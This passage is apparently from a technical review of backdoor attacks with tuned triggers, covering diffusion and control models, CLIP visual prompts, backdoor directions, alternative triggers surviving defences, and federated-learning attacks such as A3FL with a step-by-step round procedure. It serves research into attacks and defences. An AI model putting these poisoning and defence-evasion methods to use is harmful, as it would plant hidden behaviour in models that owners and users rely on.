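The first two terms give the target image with the amount of noise an image should have at stage $k$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the scheduled amounts of image and noise. The last term is what the clean model has produced by that stage, starting from triggered noise. The attacker picks a stage at random, computes the gap between the noisy target and the model's output, and adjusts the trigger while keeping the weights frozen. After each step, the attacker limits every entry of the trigger to at most 0.15 in absolute value and sets all but the largest 20% to zero, so the triggered noise still looks much like ordinary noise.

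The backdoor then needed far less poisoned data. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 for TooBad and two earlier attacks. VillanDiffusion uses a fixed trigger, a visible stop sign. UIBDiffusion tunes an invisible trigger, but on an image classifier instead of a diffusion model.

| Share of data poisoned | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
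| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

UIBDiffusion did worse than the fixed stop sign at both 5% and 10%. This suggests that tuning a trigger on a different kind of model doesn't help much, although UIBDiffusion's trigger was also much fainter, which may explain part of the difference. Some of TooBad's 60-point lead over the fixed trigger at 5% may likewise come from how the trigger is applied, because TooBad blends its trigger into the whole training image, while VillanDiffusion pastes its trigger on as a patch.

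TooBad also saved training time. With 5% of the data poisoned, its success rate came close to 100% within three to five epochs, whereas earlier attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs and twice as much poisoned data for comparable results. Truong and Le call the tuning time negligible, since tuning took about 5 minutes and 50 epochs of training took roughly 2 hours. Tuning takes up a larger share of the time if training stops after five epochs, which would take about 12 minutes. Even so, if epochs take equally long for every attack, TooBad needs 12 to 17 minutes for tuning and training together, compared with 72 to 120 minutes for the earlier attacks.

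How much less data TooBad has to poison than earlier attacks depends on the type of diffusion model. In the main experiments, it needed at least ten times less, doing better with 1% of the data than UIBDiffusion did with 10%. On noise conditional score networks, it needed only half as much, poisoning 25% of the data to reach 69%, while the earlier attacks needed 50% to reach a similar level.

### Control models

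*TrojanTO* attacks models that control simulated robots by predicting the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and desired rewards. The trigger changes three of the numbers that describe the robot's current state, such as joint angles and speeds. The attacker chooses a target action, which is a list of numbers, and the attack counts as successful only if every number in the predicted action is within a small tolerance of its target.

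The choice of target action therefore matters. In a test with a fixed trigger on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the ASR was 99.3% when the target action set every output to its maximum, but only 11.0% when it set every output to zero. Pushing an output to its limit presumably takes less precision than holding it at a middle value.

With a harder target action, the researchers compared five ways of setting the trigger's values on Walker2d and on HalfCheetah, a running task:

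| Trigger values | HalfCheetah, ASR | Walker2d, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 0% | 61.7% |
| Taken from an earlier attack | 0% | 0% |
| Taken from states where the action was close to the target | 0% | 0% |
| Learned by gradient steps | 55.7% | 36.7% |
| Far outside the normal range | 0% | 0% |

Only the learned trigger worked on both tasks. Extreme values failed, although a conspicuous fixed patch is usually enough for images. An image classifier only has to detect the patch, while these models also have to turn the signal into precise numbers.

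The comparison probably understates how much tuning can help, because the trigger stayed fixed while the attacker trained the weights. The full attack, TrojanTO, tunes the trigger and weights together, an approach inspired by IMC, the jointly tuned image attack. Its ASR averaged 71.9% over six tasks, three models and three target actions, compared with 50.7% when the attacker made the same number of trigger updates before training the weights. IMC averaged 57.5%. Baffle, an earlier attack with a fixed trigger, averaged 36.9%, even though it poisoned 10% of the data and TrojanTO poisoned only about 0.3%.

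Alternating too often between tuning the trigger and training the weights removed the benefit. On a subset of the tasks, ASR was 59% when all the trigger tuning came first, 78% with two alternations, 80% with ten, 66% with 100 and 53% with 10,000. This matches the experience with LIRA, and TrojanTO likewise freezes the trigger for the second half of training.

Gradients did not help choose which three state variables the trigger should change. This choice, equivalent to the position of the mask on an image, moved ASR between 0% and 91.5% on HalfCheetah and between 1.3% and 88.0% on Walker2d. TrojanTO used gradients to rank the variables by how sensitive the model's output was to each. Triggers on the top three and triggers on the bottom three both did worse than triggers on three chosen at random. Triggers that changed every variable had an ASR of 0% on both tasks. TrojanTO therefore tunes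 only the trigger's values and leaves the choice of variables to the attacker, as TrojanNN does with its mask.

### Visual prompts and CLIP

An image model can also be adapted by adding a learned pattern of pixels, usually a border, to every input while leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid a backdoor in this pattern, called a visual prompt. A fixed trigger patch in the corner of the image, where it overlaps the border, had an ASR above 99% in most tests. In the centre, the patch reached only about 33% on a ResNet-50 network, even when they enlarged it or poisoned 15% of the data. Because the attacker can't change the weights, the border can only interact with the patch through features the network already computes, and distance seems to make that harder.

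Huang and colleagues then tuned the central patch and the prompt alternately. With a patch of 4×4 pixels on the original 32×32 image, ASR was 61.6% on ResNet-50, 96.4% and 93.0% on two other image models, and 99.9% on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Tuning wasn't necessary for CLIP, since a fixed patch in the centre already worked. With clean prompts, the tuned patches had an ASR of between 10.0% and 27.4%. Chance is about 10%, so the patches alone had a small effect on some models, but most of their success came from the backdoor.

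*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) moved the attack to federated learning, where clients jointly train a text prompt for CLIP. CLIP's weights stay frozen, and the clients send the server only their prompts. Malicious clients alternate between adjusting the prompt and adjusting the trigger, a faint pattern added to the image, so that CLIP's embedding of a triggered image moves towards its embedding of the target class's name. They average their patterns among themselves. When each client had images from only some of the classes, ASR across eight datasets ranged from 31.9% to 98.6% with one version of CLIP and from 68.2% to 99.5% with another. The main results don't include a fixed trigger, or the tuned trigger with a prompt trained without the attack. CLIP's weights are public, so the tuned pattern might fool the model even without the malicious prompt. The results therefore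 don't establish how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor.

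## Does a tuned trigger work because of the features it activates?

Tuned triggers may work because they activate neurons that clean inputs leave mostly idle. Retraining could then connect those neurons to the target class without affecting the model's predictions on clean inputs. TrojanNN is the usual example, although it selects neurons by their weights alone. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing the neurons that clean and triggered inputs activate most.

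### The neuron-separation ratio

They looked at the last layer before the output. Let $N_c$ be the $k$ neurons that clean inputs activate most, and $N_t$ the $k$ neurons that triggered inputs activate most. The neuron-separation ratio is

$$1-\frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|}.$$

The ratio is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose $k$ is 4, clean inputs most strongly activate neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and triggered inputs most strongly activate neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6. Two neurons are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the ratio is $1-2/6$, or about 0.67, even though each list shares half its neurons with the other.

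The table gives the ratio before and after a defence that prunes neurons and then fine-tunes the model. It also repeats each attack's ASR with a faint 3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10. The Adversarial Backdoor Embedding attack trains the model to give triggered and clean inputs similar features.

| Model | Ratio | Ratio after pruning | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 0.54 | 0.18 | 74.3% |
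| BadNets (fixed patch) | 0.59 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| TrojanNN | 0.61 | 0.19 | 91.5% |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.61 | 0.37 | 100% |
| IMC (joint tuning) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 100% |
| Reflection attack | 0.65 | 0.27 | 52.1% or 79.2% |

Pang and colleagues concluded that the separation indicates how effective an attack is. The ratio clearly distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, but it predicts attack strength poorly. The reflection attack has the highest ratio but is not the strongest, whichever of the benchmark's two conflicting ASRs is correct. TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor have the same ratio but different ASRs. Adversarial Backdoor Embedding has the lowest ratio, as it was designed to, yet slightly outperforms BadNets.

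The paper doesn't state how visible the triggers were when the team measured the ratio. In its defence tests, the same six attacks started with ASRs between 93.3% and 100%, and the two attacks with the lowest ratios had the lowest ASRs. That fits the conclusion better, but the rates are too close together to rank the attacks.

Tuning also appears to add little separation. The fixed patch already reaches 0.59, compared with 0.61 for TrojanNN and 0.64 for joint tuning. At these ratios, clean and triggered inputs share about 58%, 56% and 53% of their most active neurons, respectively.

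Part of the separation may reflect the change of class. Neurons just before the output tend to respond to particular classes, so pictures of cats and pictures of trucks should activate different ones in any accurate model. A working trigger makes the model classify a cat as the target class, which would raise the ratio even if the trigger activated only the target class's ordinary neurons. Comparing triggered images with clean images of the target class would test for this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

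As expected, pruning lowered the ratio in every backdoored model, because the defence removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. Latent Backdoor and IMC kept the highest ratios and also survived the defence best, so the separation seems to indicate whether a backdoor is still present.

### Existing features and new ones

A fixed patch can have a high ratio because training builds a detector for it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses this process in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker shifts a small share of one class's points in a chosen direction, the trigger, and relabels them as the other class.

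Their result for a model trained without any poisoned data shows how a trigger can work through existing features alone. Its attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\Phi(-S-qc),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $S$ is the distance from the centre of each cloud to the boundary, and $q$ is the trigger's strength, both measured relative to the noise in the data. The alignment $c$ is −1 if the trigger points straight towards the target class and 0 if it is unrelated to the difference between the classes. With $S=2$ and $q=4$, an unrelated trigger succeeds 2% of the time, one with $c=-0.5$ succeeds 50% of the time, and one that points straight at the target class succeeds 98% of the time. Seddik and Seddik point out that this last case "is not a backdoor", since the attacker hasn't changed the model.

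An unrelated trigger needs poisoned data, and the amount depends on whether the model can learn new features. A linear model can't, so the attack's success depends on $\rho q^2$, where $\rho$ is the poisoned share of the attacked class and $q$ is the trigger's strength. If the attacker cuts that share to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger has to be ten times as strong for the attack to succeed equally well. Seddik and Seddik added a neuron that responds to the square of one feature. If training turns that feature towards the trigger, success depends on $\rho q^4$, and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. When they let gradient descent choose the feature, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

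These results are for fixed triggers, but they suggest two ways a tuned trigger could succeed. It could imitate features that already lead to the target class, as an adversarial example does, or it could give training a convenient starting point for a new detector. Either could produce a high ASR on the backdoored model.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues tried to identify what a backdoor adds to a model's features. Their method takes images that the model classifies correctly, applies the original trigger to copies of them, and averages the features of each group. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

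$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

If the model had only two features, with averages of $(1,2)$ for clean images and $(4,6)$ for triggered ones, the difference would be $(3,4)$. Its length is 5, so $d$ would be $(0.6,0.8)$.

To check that this direction matters, they moved the features of clean images along it and recorded the model's output. For an image $x$ with features $F(x)$, the new features are

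$$F(x)+u\,\Delta\,d,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between that image's clean and triggered features, and $u$ runs from 0 to 1.5. (The printed formula leaves out $\Delta$, but the text defines it.) An image with features $(1,1)$ and a distance of 5 would move to $(2.5,3)$ at $u=0.5$ and to $(4,5)$ at $u=1$.

The test used 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at $u=0.6$ and nearly 100% at $u=1$. Moving along the direction is therefore enough to produce the target class, at least for this fixed patch.

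Abad and colleagues also take the smooth rise as evidence that the direction captures the backdoor mechanism, but it doesn't show that the direction is specific to the backdoor. They measured the features just before the model's final layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. As the features move along a straight line, each score changes at a constant rate, and converting such scores into probabilities normally gives a smooth curve. Moving the features along the average difference between ordinary images of two classes would probably give a similar curve.

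Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, provide stronger evidence, because they removed the direction as well as adding it. They averaged the differences between clean and triggered versions of the same images, scaled the result to a unit vector $r$, and changed the weight matrices $W$ that write to the model's main stream of features:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-rr^{\top}W.$$

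This deletes the component of each matrix's output along $r$. Across 33 models whose ASR had been at least 90%, average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. Some of these models had TrojanNN triggers. The only attack that still worked was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the direction isn't just the one the model normally uses to recognise the target class. A model that could no longer recognise one of ten equally common classes would lose up to 10 points of clean accuracy, but these models lost 1.5 points while their ASR fell to 0.3%. The method worked on both fixed and tuned triggers, so the direction seems to be a product of backdoor training in general. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses a similar averaged direction to counter backdoors while a model is running.

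### Alternative triggers

If a backdoor corresponds to a direction in feature space, other changes to the input might move the features the same way. Abad and colleagues call these alternative triggers. Their feature-guided search starts from a clean image and uses projected gradient descent (PGD), with the sign reversed, to maximise

$$J(x)=-\ell(f(x),t)+\beta\,F(x)\cdot d.$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class $t$, and the second rewards features that lie further along the backdoor direction. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in the main experiments. The search took 200 steps and could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range.

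Each search produces a perturbation for one image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a single shared pattern to future work.

They then repaired backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and searched again for alternative triggers. One defence, BAN, fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons to cause errors. The other, NAD, fine-tunes it to match the internal attention maps of a clean model. The table gives the ASR of the original and alternative triggers after each repair. WaNet warps the image, Blend overlays a faint picture, and Input-Aware is Nguyen and Tran's attack with image-specific triggers.

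| Attack | BAN, original | BAN, alternative | NAD, original | NAD, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The original triggers mostly succeeded close to 10% of the time, as expected by chance, but the alternative ones succeeded 74% to 87% of the time after BAN and 63% to 85% after NAD. Abad and colleagues conclude that these defences disable the trigger and leave the backdoor in place. They don't state the perturbation limit for these tests. Their main text uses 32/255, while an appendix gives 8/255 as the default. The results would be considerably more impressive at the smaller limit.

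In another experiment, they fine-tuned backdoored models on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, those triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time for BadNets, WaNet and Blend. They attribute this to a broad backdoor region that offers many routes to the target class. The result may also mean that the brief fine-tuning, which used triggered images for only a tenth of its data, did little to make the models resistant to adversarial examples.

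### Does the search use the backdoor?

The second term is meant to make the search exploit the backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness. If the backdoor made the target class easier to reach, this term might help. The next table compares the guided search with plain targeted PGD, which uses only the first term, on ResNet-18 with the same limit of 32/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain / guided | CIFAR-100, plain / guided | TinyImageNet, plain / guided |
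|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% / 99.8% | 98.4% / 96.3% | 93.2% / 89.5% |
| Blend | 99.7% / 99.5% | 95.5% / 94.2% | 98.1% / 97.5% |
| WaNet | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 98.7% | 96.4% / 96.3% |
| Input-Aware | 93.6% / 92.4% | 82.1% / 80.0% | 68.8% / 63.4% |

Plain PGD did better in eleven of the twelve settings and tied in the other. According to the appendix, it also took 20 steps, a tenth as many as the guided search. An attacker who wants the model to predict the target class therefore gains nothing from knowing the backdoor direction.

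Abad and colleagues interpret the similar scores differently. They found that plain PGD also moved features along the backdoor direction, though less than the guided search did, and inferred that both methods reach the same large backdoor region. But they also found that moving along this direction mainly raises the target class's score. Suppose the final layer computes that score as $3F_1+4F_2$ and the direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, as in the earlier example. Any change that raises the score by 5 then moves the features 1 unit along the direction. In a real model, the direction only partly matches the score's weights, but some alignment should still appear in any successful attack on the target class.

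Karayalçin and colleagues compared PGD perturbations with the backdoor direction at every layer of their vision transformers. For WaNet and another faint trigger, perturbations that led to the target class were already more aligned with the direction than the others in the middle layers, which suggests that they used the backdoor. For BadNets, the difference appeared only in the last layers, and the researchers attribute it mostly to the model predicting the target class. Abad and colleagues measured alignment only just before the final layer, where it is hardest to tell whether alignment reflects use of the backdoor or just the predicted class.

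The paper's definition of the backdoor region adds to the problem. The paper first describes the region as some part of the feature space that the model assigns to the target class, but later defines it as everything assigned to that class. Under the second definition, every successful targeted adversarial example reaches the backdoor region, and so does an ordinary photograph of the target class. Even a clean model would have such a region. Any search that reached the target class would then count as using the backdoor, so its success would not be evidence of how the trigger works.

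Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, might show whether the backdoor is an especially easy way to cause misclassification, but the evidence conflicts. Abad and colleagues found that untargeted PGD rarely led to the target class on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. However, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) and *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) both report that adversarial examples resembled triggered images in backdoored models but not in clean ones. In the 2024 paper, backdoored models were also very likely to assign these examples to the target class.

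The conflict may come partly from how the attacker installs the backdoor. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the bias towards the target class appeared in models backdoored by poisoning, but not in models whose weights the researchers edited directly. The number of classes may also matter. Karayalçin and colleagues saw a stronger bias on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, where untargeted PGD sent fewer than 1% of images to the target class in models with TrojanNN triggers. Neither factor explains the results of Abad and colleagues, who poisoned their models and used CIFAR-10.

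### The missing control

The most direct test would be to run the same targeted search on a clean model. Abad and colleagues applied the original triggers to clean models, found success rates close to chance, and concluded that those models have no inherent backdoor region. But they found their alternative triggers through a search, and neither the main text nor the appendices report running that search on a clean model.

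Without this control, the success rates after repair show only that an attacker with access to the weights can still push many images into the target class, which is also true of most ordinary classifiers. They don't measure how much of the backdoor survived. A clean model might even score higher than the repaired ones. A second useful control would be to run the search towards other classes in the same repaired model, since a surviving backdoor should make the target class easier to reach than the rest. *Universal Soldier* (2023) studies such searches and illustrates the problem on handwritten digits. A search towards an ordinary class has to use that class's own features, while a search towards the backdoored class can use either the class's features or the trigger's.

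Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a related search and included a clean-model control. They started from the original trigger and looked for a single perturbation that would make it work again on all images, changing each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average ASR across their attacks and defences.

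| Model and data | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

Repaired models were more vulnerable in every case, by 9 to 31 points, so part of the backdoor probably survived. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the search's success didn't require a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested BAN and NAD in that same setting, and their search was less restricted because it could choose a new perturbation for each image.

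Even the 9-point gap on CIFAR-10 is somewhat inflated, because two of the six defences often failed to disable the original trigger. One of them left four of the seven attacks with ASRs above 97%. For the four defences that reduced the average ASR below 7%, the search succeeded 92.2% of the time, 7 points more than on clean models.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what remained of the backdoor without searching for a trigger, by comparing how the neurons most affected by the original trigger responded in the backdoored, repaired and clean models. Their score is 1 if the repaired model's responses match the backdoored model's, and 0 if they are only as similar as a clean model's are. For example, if the similarity to the backdoored model were 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.4 for the clean one, that layer's score would be $(0.8-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or 0.67. Scores stayed high after several defences,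 and higher scores usually went with more successful trigger searches. The score subtracts the similarity a clean model would show, so a high score is better evidence that backdoor features survive than a high ASR alone. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models by running the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one.

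A control model trained without poisoning is needed even when one pattern works on many images. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 such models and found 315 input changes that behaved like triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same class.

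Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, had already found alternative triggers that passed this control. They added noise and a denoising step to a backdoored classifier, which made its adversarial examples show visible patches of colour. A person then chose a colour or cropped a patch to use as a new trigger. Triggers made from a handful of images worked on many other images, sometimes better than the original trigger, but the same procedure failed to break clean classifiers. The method depends on human judgement, and they tested it mainly on backdoors with patch triggers.

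## How is a trigger adapted to training still to come?

An attacker who can examine a model after a repair can search for a new trigger that suits it. Many attackers, however, must choose a trigger before other people train the model further. That training changes the weights and may weaken the connections the backdoor relies on, so the trigger may work less well. Training-dynamics-aware attacks predict these changes and tune the trigger to suit them.

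Most such attacks target federated learning, where the weights change every round. Suppose the server averages the updates of ten clients with equal amounts of data, and one of them is malicious. The trigger sets a pixel to 1, the pixel influences the target class through a weight of 0.5, and the attack needs a contribution of 1. The malicious client raises the weight to 1 in its own copy of the model, where the trigger then works. If the nine honest clients leave the weight at 0.5, the average is only 0.55. If the ten clients are drawn from 100, the malicious one takes part in about one round out of ten. If honest training removes 5% of the remaining increase in the weight each round, about 60% of the original increase is left after ten rounds.

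### F3BA: tuning for a gap in activations

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tried to put the backdoor where honest training would leave it alone. Their attack, F3BA, first alters a small share of weights that matter little to the ordinary task, usually 1% of each layer. To find them, the malicious client compares the last two global models it received:

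$$S=(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}})\odot\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

A weight that went from 0.5 to 0.3 scores −0.06, and one that went from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.1. Weights that recent training moved towards zero get the lowest scores. F3BA keeps the size of these weights but sets their signs so that the trigger produces larger activations.

The attacker also tunes the pattern. If $A(x)$ is the vector of activations in the first layer, the aim is

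$$\max_p\;\big\lVert A(x\oplus r)-A(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Each change to the pattern changes which signs suit it, so the attacker alternates between adjusting the pattern and resetting the signs. As in TrojanNN, this stage does not use the target class. The client later trains on clean and triggered images, which connects the enlarged activations to the attacker's label.

Fang and Chen tested the parts separately with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a server that clipped the model's weights and added noise to them. After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, training alone gave an ASR of 87.0%, adding the sign changes raised it to 88.9%, and tuning the trigger raised it to 99.0%. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 50.8%, 71.4% and 98.8%. However, a fifth of the clients is a large share for an attacker to control. F3BA also does not really forecast later training. It relies on the assumption that weights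 which mattered little in recent rounds will continue to matter little, and it fits the trigger only to the current model.

### A3FL's nested optimisation

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, measured how well such triggers work before and after the server averages the updates. With five of 100 clients compromised, F3BA's ASR was 100% on the malicious client's own model as soon as the attack started, but below 20% on the global model for the first few rounds. The other three attacks they compared, two with fixed triggers and one with a tuned trigger, had the same kind of gap.

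A malicious client can't accurately predict the next global model because it can't see the honest clients' data and doesn't know how the server combines the updates. Zhang and colleagues instead use a pessimistic forecast, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the global model to ignore it. They reason that a trigger that still works on that model should also survive ordinary training, which doesn't target it.

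This makes the attack a nested optimisation, like LIRA's:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus r),t)+\lambda\,\ell(f_{\theta'}(x\oplus r),t)\big],$$

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\vartheta}(x\oplus r),y)\big].$$

The current global model is $\theta$, and the simulated one is $\theta'$. In the second line, the simulated model starts from $\theta$ and learns to give triggered images their true label $y$. In the first line, the trigger has to produce the target class $t$ on both models, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the simulated model.

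The two lines conflict because each improvement in the trigger gives the simulated model something new to unlearn. In the two-pixel example used for IMC, the trigger can change pixels with weights of 1 and 0.8 by a total of 1. Putting the whole change on the first pixel contributes 1 to the current model. Suppose that unlearning then lowers each weight by half of its pixel's change. The first weight falls to 0.5, so the trigger contributes 0.5 to the simulated model, for a total of 1.5 over both models. If the attacker splits the change equally, the trigger contributes only 0.9 to the current model. But unlearning then lowers each weight by only 0.25, to 0.75 and 0.55, so the trigger contributes 0.65 to the simulated model and the total is 1.55. When both models count equally, the better trigger is therefore one that is slightly weaker on the current model but depends less on any one connection.

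### One round of A3FL

When the server selects a malicious client, the round goes as follows:

1. The client receives the global model and makes a copy to serve as the simulated model.
2. On a batch of its own images, it takes several gradient steps on the pattern to lower the loss on both models.
3. It takes one gradient step on the copy, using triggered images with their true labels.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on further batches.
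5. It stamps the finished trigger on a quarter of its images, relabels them as the target class, trains the received model on the mixture and returns the update.

The client uses the simulated model only to shape the trigger and never sends it to the server. If the server selects several malicious clients in the same round, one of them computes the trigger and the rest use it.

In the equation, the model has fully unlearned the trigger, but the procedure moves the copy only part of the way there. Zhang and colleagues chose this because a copy that had completely unlearned the trigger would make it hard to optimise the trigger even for the current model. They also multiply $\lambda$ by the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, so the copy has less influence as it moves away from the current model. Like IMC, the procedure holds the weights fixed while it adjusts the trigger.

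### What the forecast adds

In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the attackers could act only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, and the server picked ten of the 100 clients each round. With a single compromised client and a server that limited the size of updates, A3FL's ASR was 99.75%, while the best of the other four attacks reached 13.9%. Two of those four, F3BA and one other, also tuned their triggers, so tuning alone was not enough to succeed under these conditions.

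However, that lead doesn't come from the forecast. Zhang and colleagues varied the base value of $\lambda$ from 0, which removes the simulated model from the objective, to 1. With the same kind of server, ASR changed by only about half a percentage point. A more likely reason is that A3FL tunes the pattern directly towards the target class on the latest global model, whereas F3BA only widens the gap in activations. Dao and colleagues later found an error in A3FL's published code that let pixels take impossible values, which may also have inflated the result.

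Forecasting later training matters more once the poisoning stops. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with 20 compromised clients and a server that only averaged the updates, then continued training without further poisoning.

| Rounds after the attack | Without the simulated model | With the simulated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 69.0% | 84.7% |

The simulated model made no difference at first, but it improved the result by 4 points after 500 rounds and by 16 after 1,000. This is the most direct evidence that anticipating training helps, although it comes from one setting and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs.

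In a separate test with five compromised clients and a server that limited the size of updates, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% after 1,000 rounds, while the four other attacks, some with fixed triggers and some with tuned ones, soon fell below 50%. A3FL without the forecast still had an ASR of 69% after 1,000 rounds in the test with 20 clients, so much of its durability probably comes from tuning the trigger on the global model.

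With only one or two malicious clients, every attack, including A3FL, did worse when it began in the first round of training than when it began later. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model changes a great deal early in training, which easily erases the backdoor. With five malicious clients, A3FL still led the other attacks by at least 62 points.

### An objection to the forecast

Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, doubted that triggers tuned for local models fail to transfer to the global model, because such triggers did transfer in their own experiments. They also doubted the solution, pointing out that nobody had shown that a model which has unlearned the trigger is closer to the next global model than the current one is.

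The second point is correct, but a pessimistic forecast can be useful without being accurate, because preparing for worse conditions than actually occur can leave a margin of safety. Whether it is useful has to be judged from results like those in the table above, which show a benefit only in the long run.

Their own attack, DPOT, computes a new trigger for the current global model in each round, without forecasting how the model will change. It chooses the positions of the trigger's pixels as well as their values. The malicious clients then train normally on partly poisoned data. Because the trigger already works on the global model, the poisoned images produce only a small loss and change the weights very little. This makes a malicious update look like an honest one.

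For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the target class's score has size $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model already gives to that class. An arbitrary trigger with $q=0.1$ gives a gradient of size 0.9, while a well-tuned one with $q=0.99$ gives 0.01, about 90 times smaller, so training on it changes the weights less. However, if the trigger needs no change to the weights, training plants no backdoor, and the attacker has found an adversarial pattern for a nearly clean model.

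DPOT's triggers outperformed A3FL's when 5% of clients were malicious and both attacks could only poison data. Zhang, Gong and Reiter attribute this to DPOT's freedom to choose the trigger's position and shape. Their explanation is plausible, because position also made a large difference in Rakin and colleagues' partly tuned attack.

### Later forecasts

Three attacks from 2025 are based on different assumptions about what the trigger has to withstand. The table gives each attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 with a server that only averages updates, next to the same team's result for A3FL. The rows are not comparable with one another because the teams gave the attackers different numbers of clients and rounds.

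| Attack | What the trigger has to suit | ASR | A3FL in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDBA | The latest global model | 100% | 100% |
| SPA | The target class's features | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| DOPA, mild data skew | Several simulated clients | 100% | 99.2% |
| DOPA, extreme data skew | Several simulated clients | 100% | 17.0% |

**EDBA.** Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, re-tune the trigger as the model changes. They don't tune it towards the target class. Instead, they look for a pattern that makes the model's output on a triggered image as different as possible from its output on the clean one:

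$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[d\big(f_\theta(x\oplus r),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\big].$$

The distance $d$ grows as the cosine similarity of the two outputs falls. Local training then ties the pattern to the attacker's label. Wang and colleagues reason that honest updates will dilute a backdoor less if it has little in common with the main task. Since the model has to learn each new trigger, they replace the old one only when the best pattern has changed by more than about 10%.

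The EDBA paper's comparison gives little reason to prefer EDBA to A3FL. The paper states that two defences easily degrade rival methods, including A3FL, but it reports a 100% attack success rate (ASR) for A3FL against both. Across all seven ways of combining updates, A3FL scored between 99.95% and 100%, and EDBA between 99.75% and 100%. EDBA may have more of an advantage in durability. When the attackers left after 400 rounds, its ASR stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds, while BadNets and Neurotoxin, which use fixed triggers, gradually declined. Adding EDBA's trigger to A3FL also made the backdoor take hold faster and last longer.

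*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on an implicit forecast that honest clients will keep training the model to recognise the target class. A backdoor that uses that class's own features should therefore last as long as those features do. The idea resembles Latent Backdoor, and *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already brought it to federated learning with a trigger generator retrained for each new global model.

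SPA first tunes a trigger pattern so that the current global model assigns triggered images to the target class. A second loss term keeps the pattern from changing the direction of the features when added to images already in that class. The client then trains its weights to bring the features of triggered images close to those of the target class, while keeping the features of clean images unchanged.

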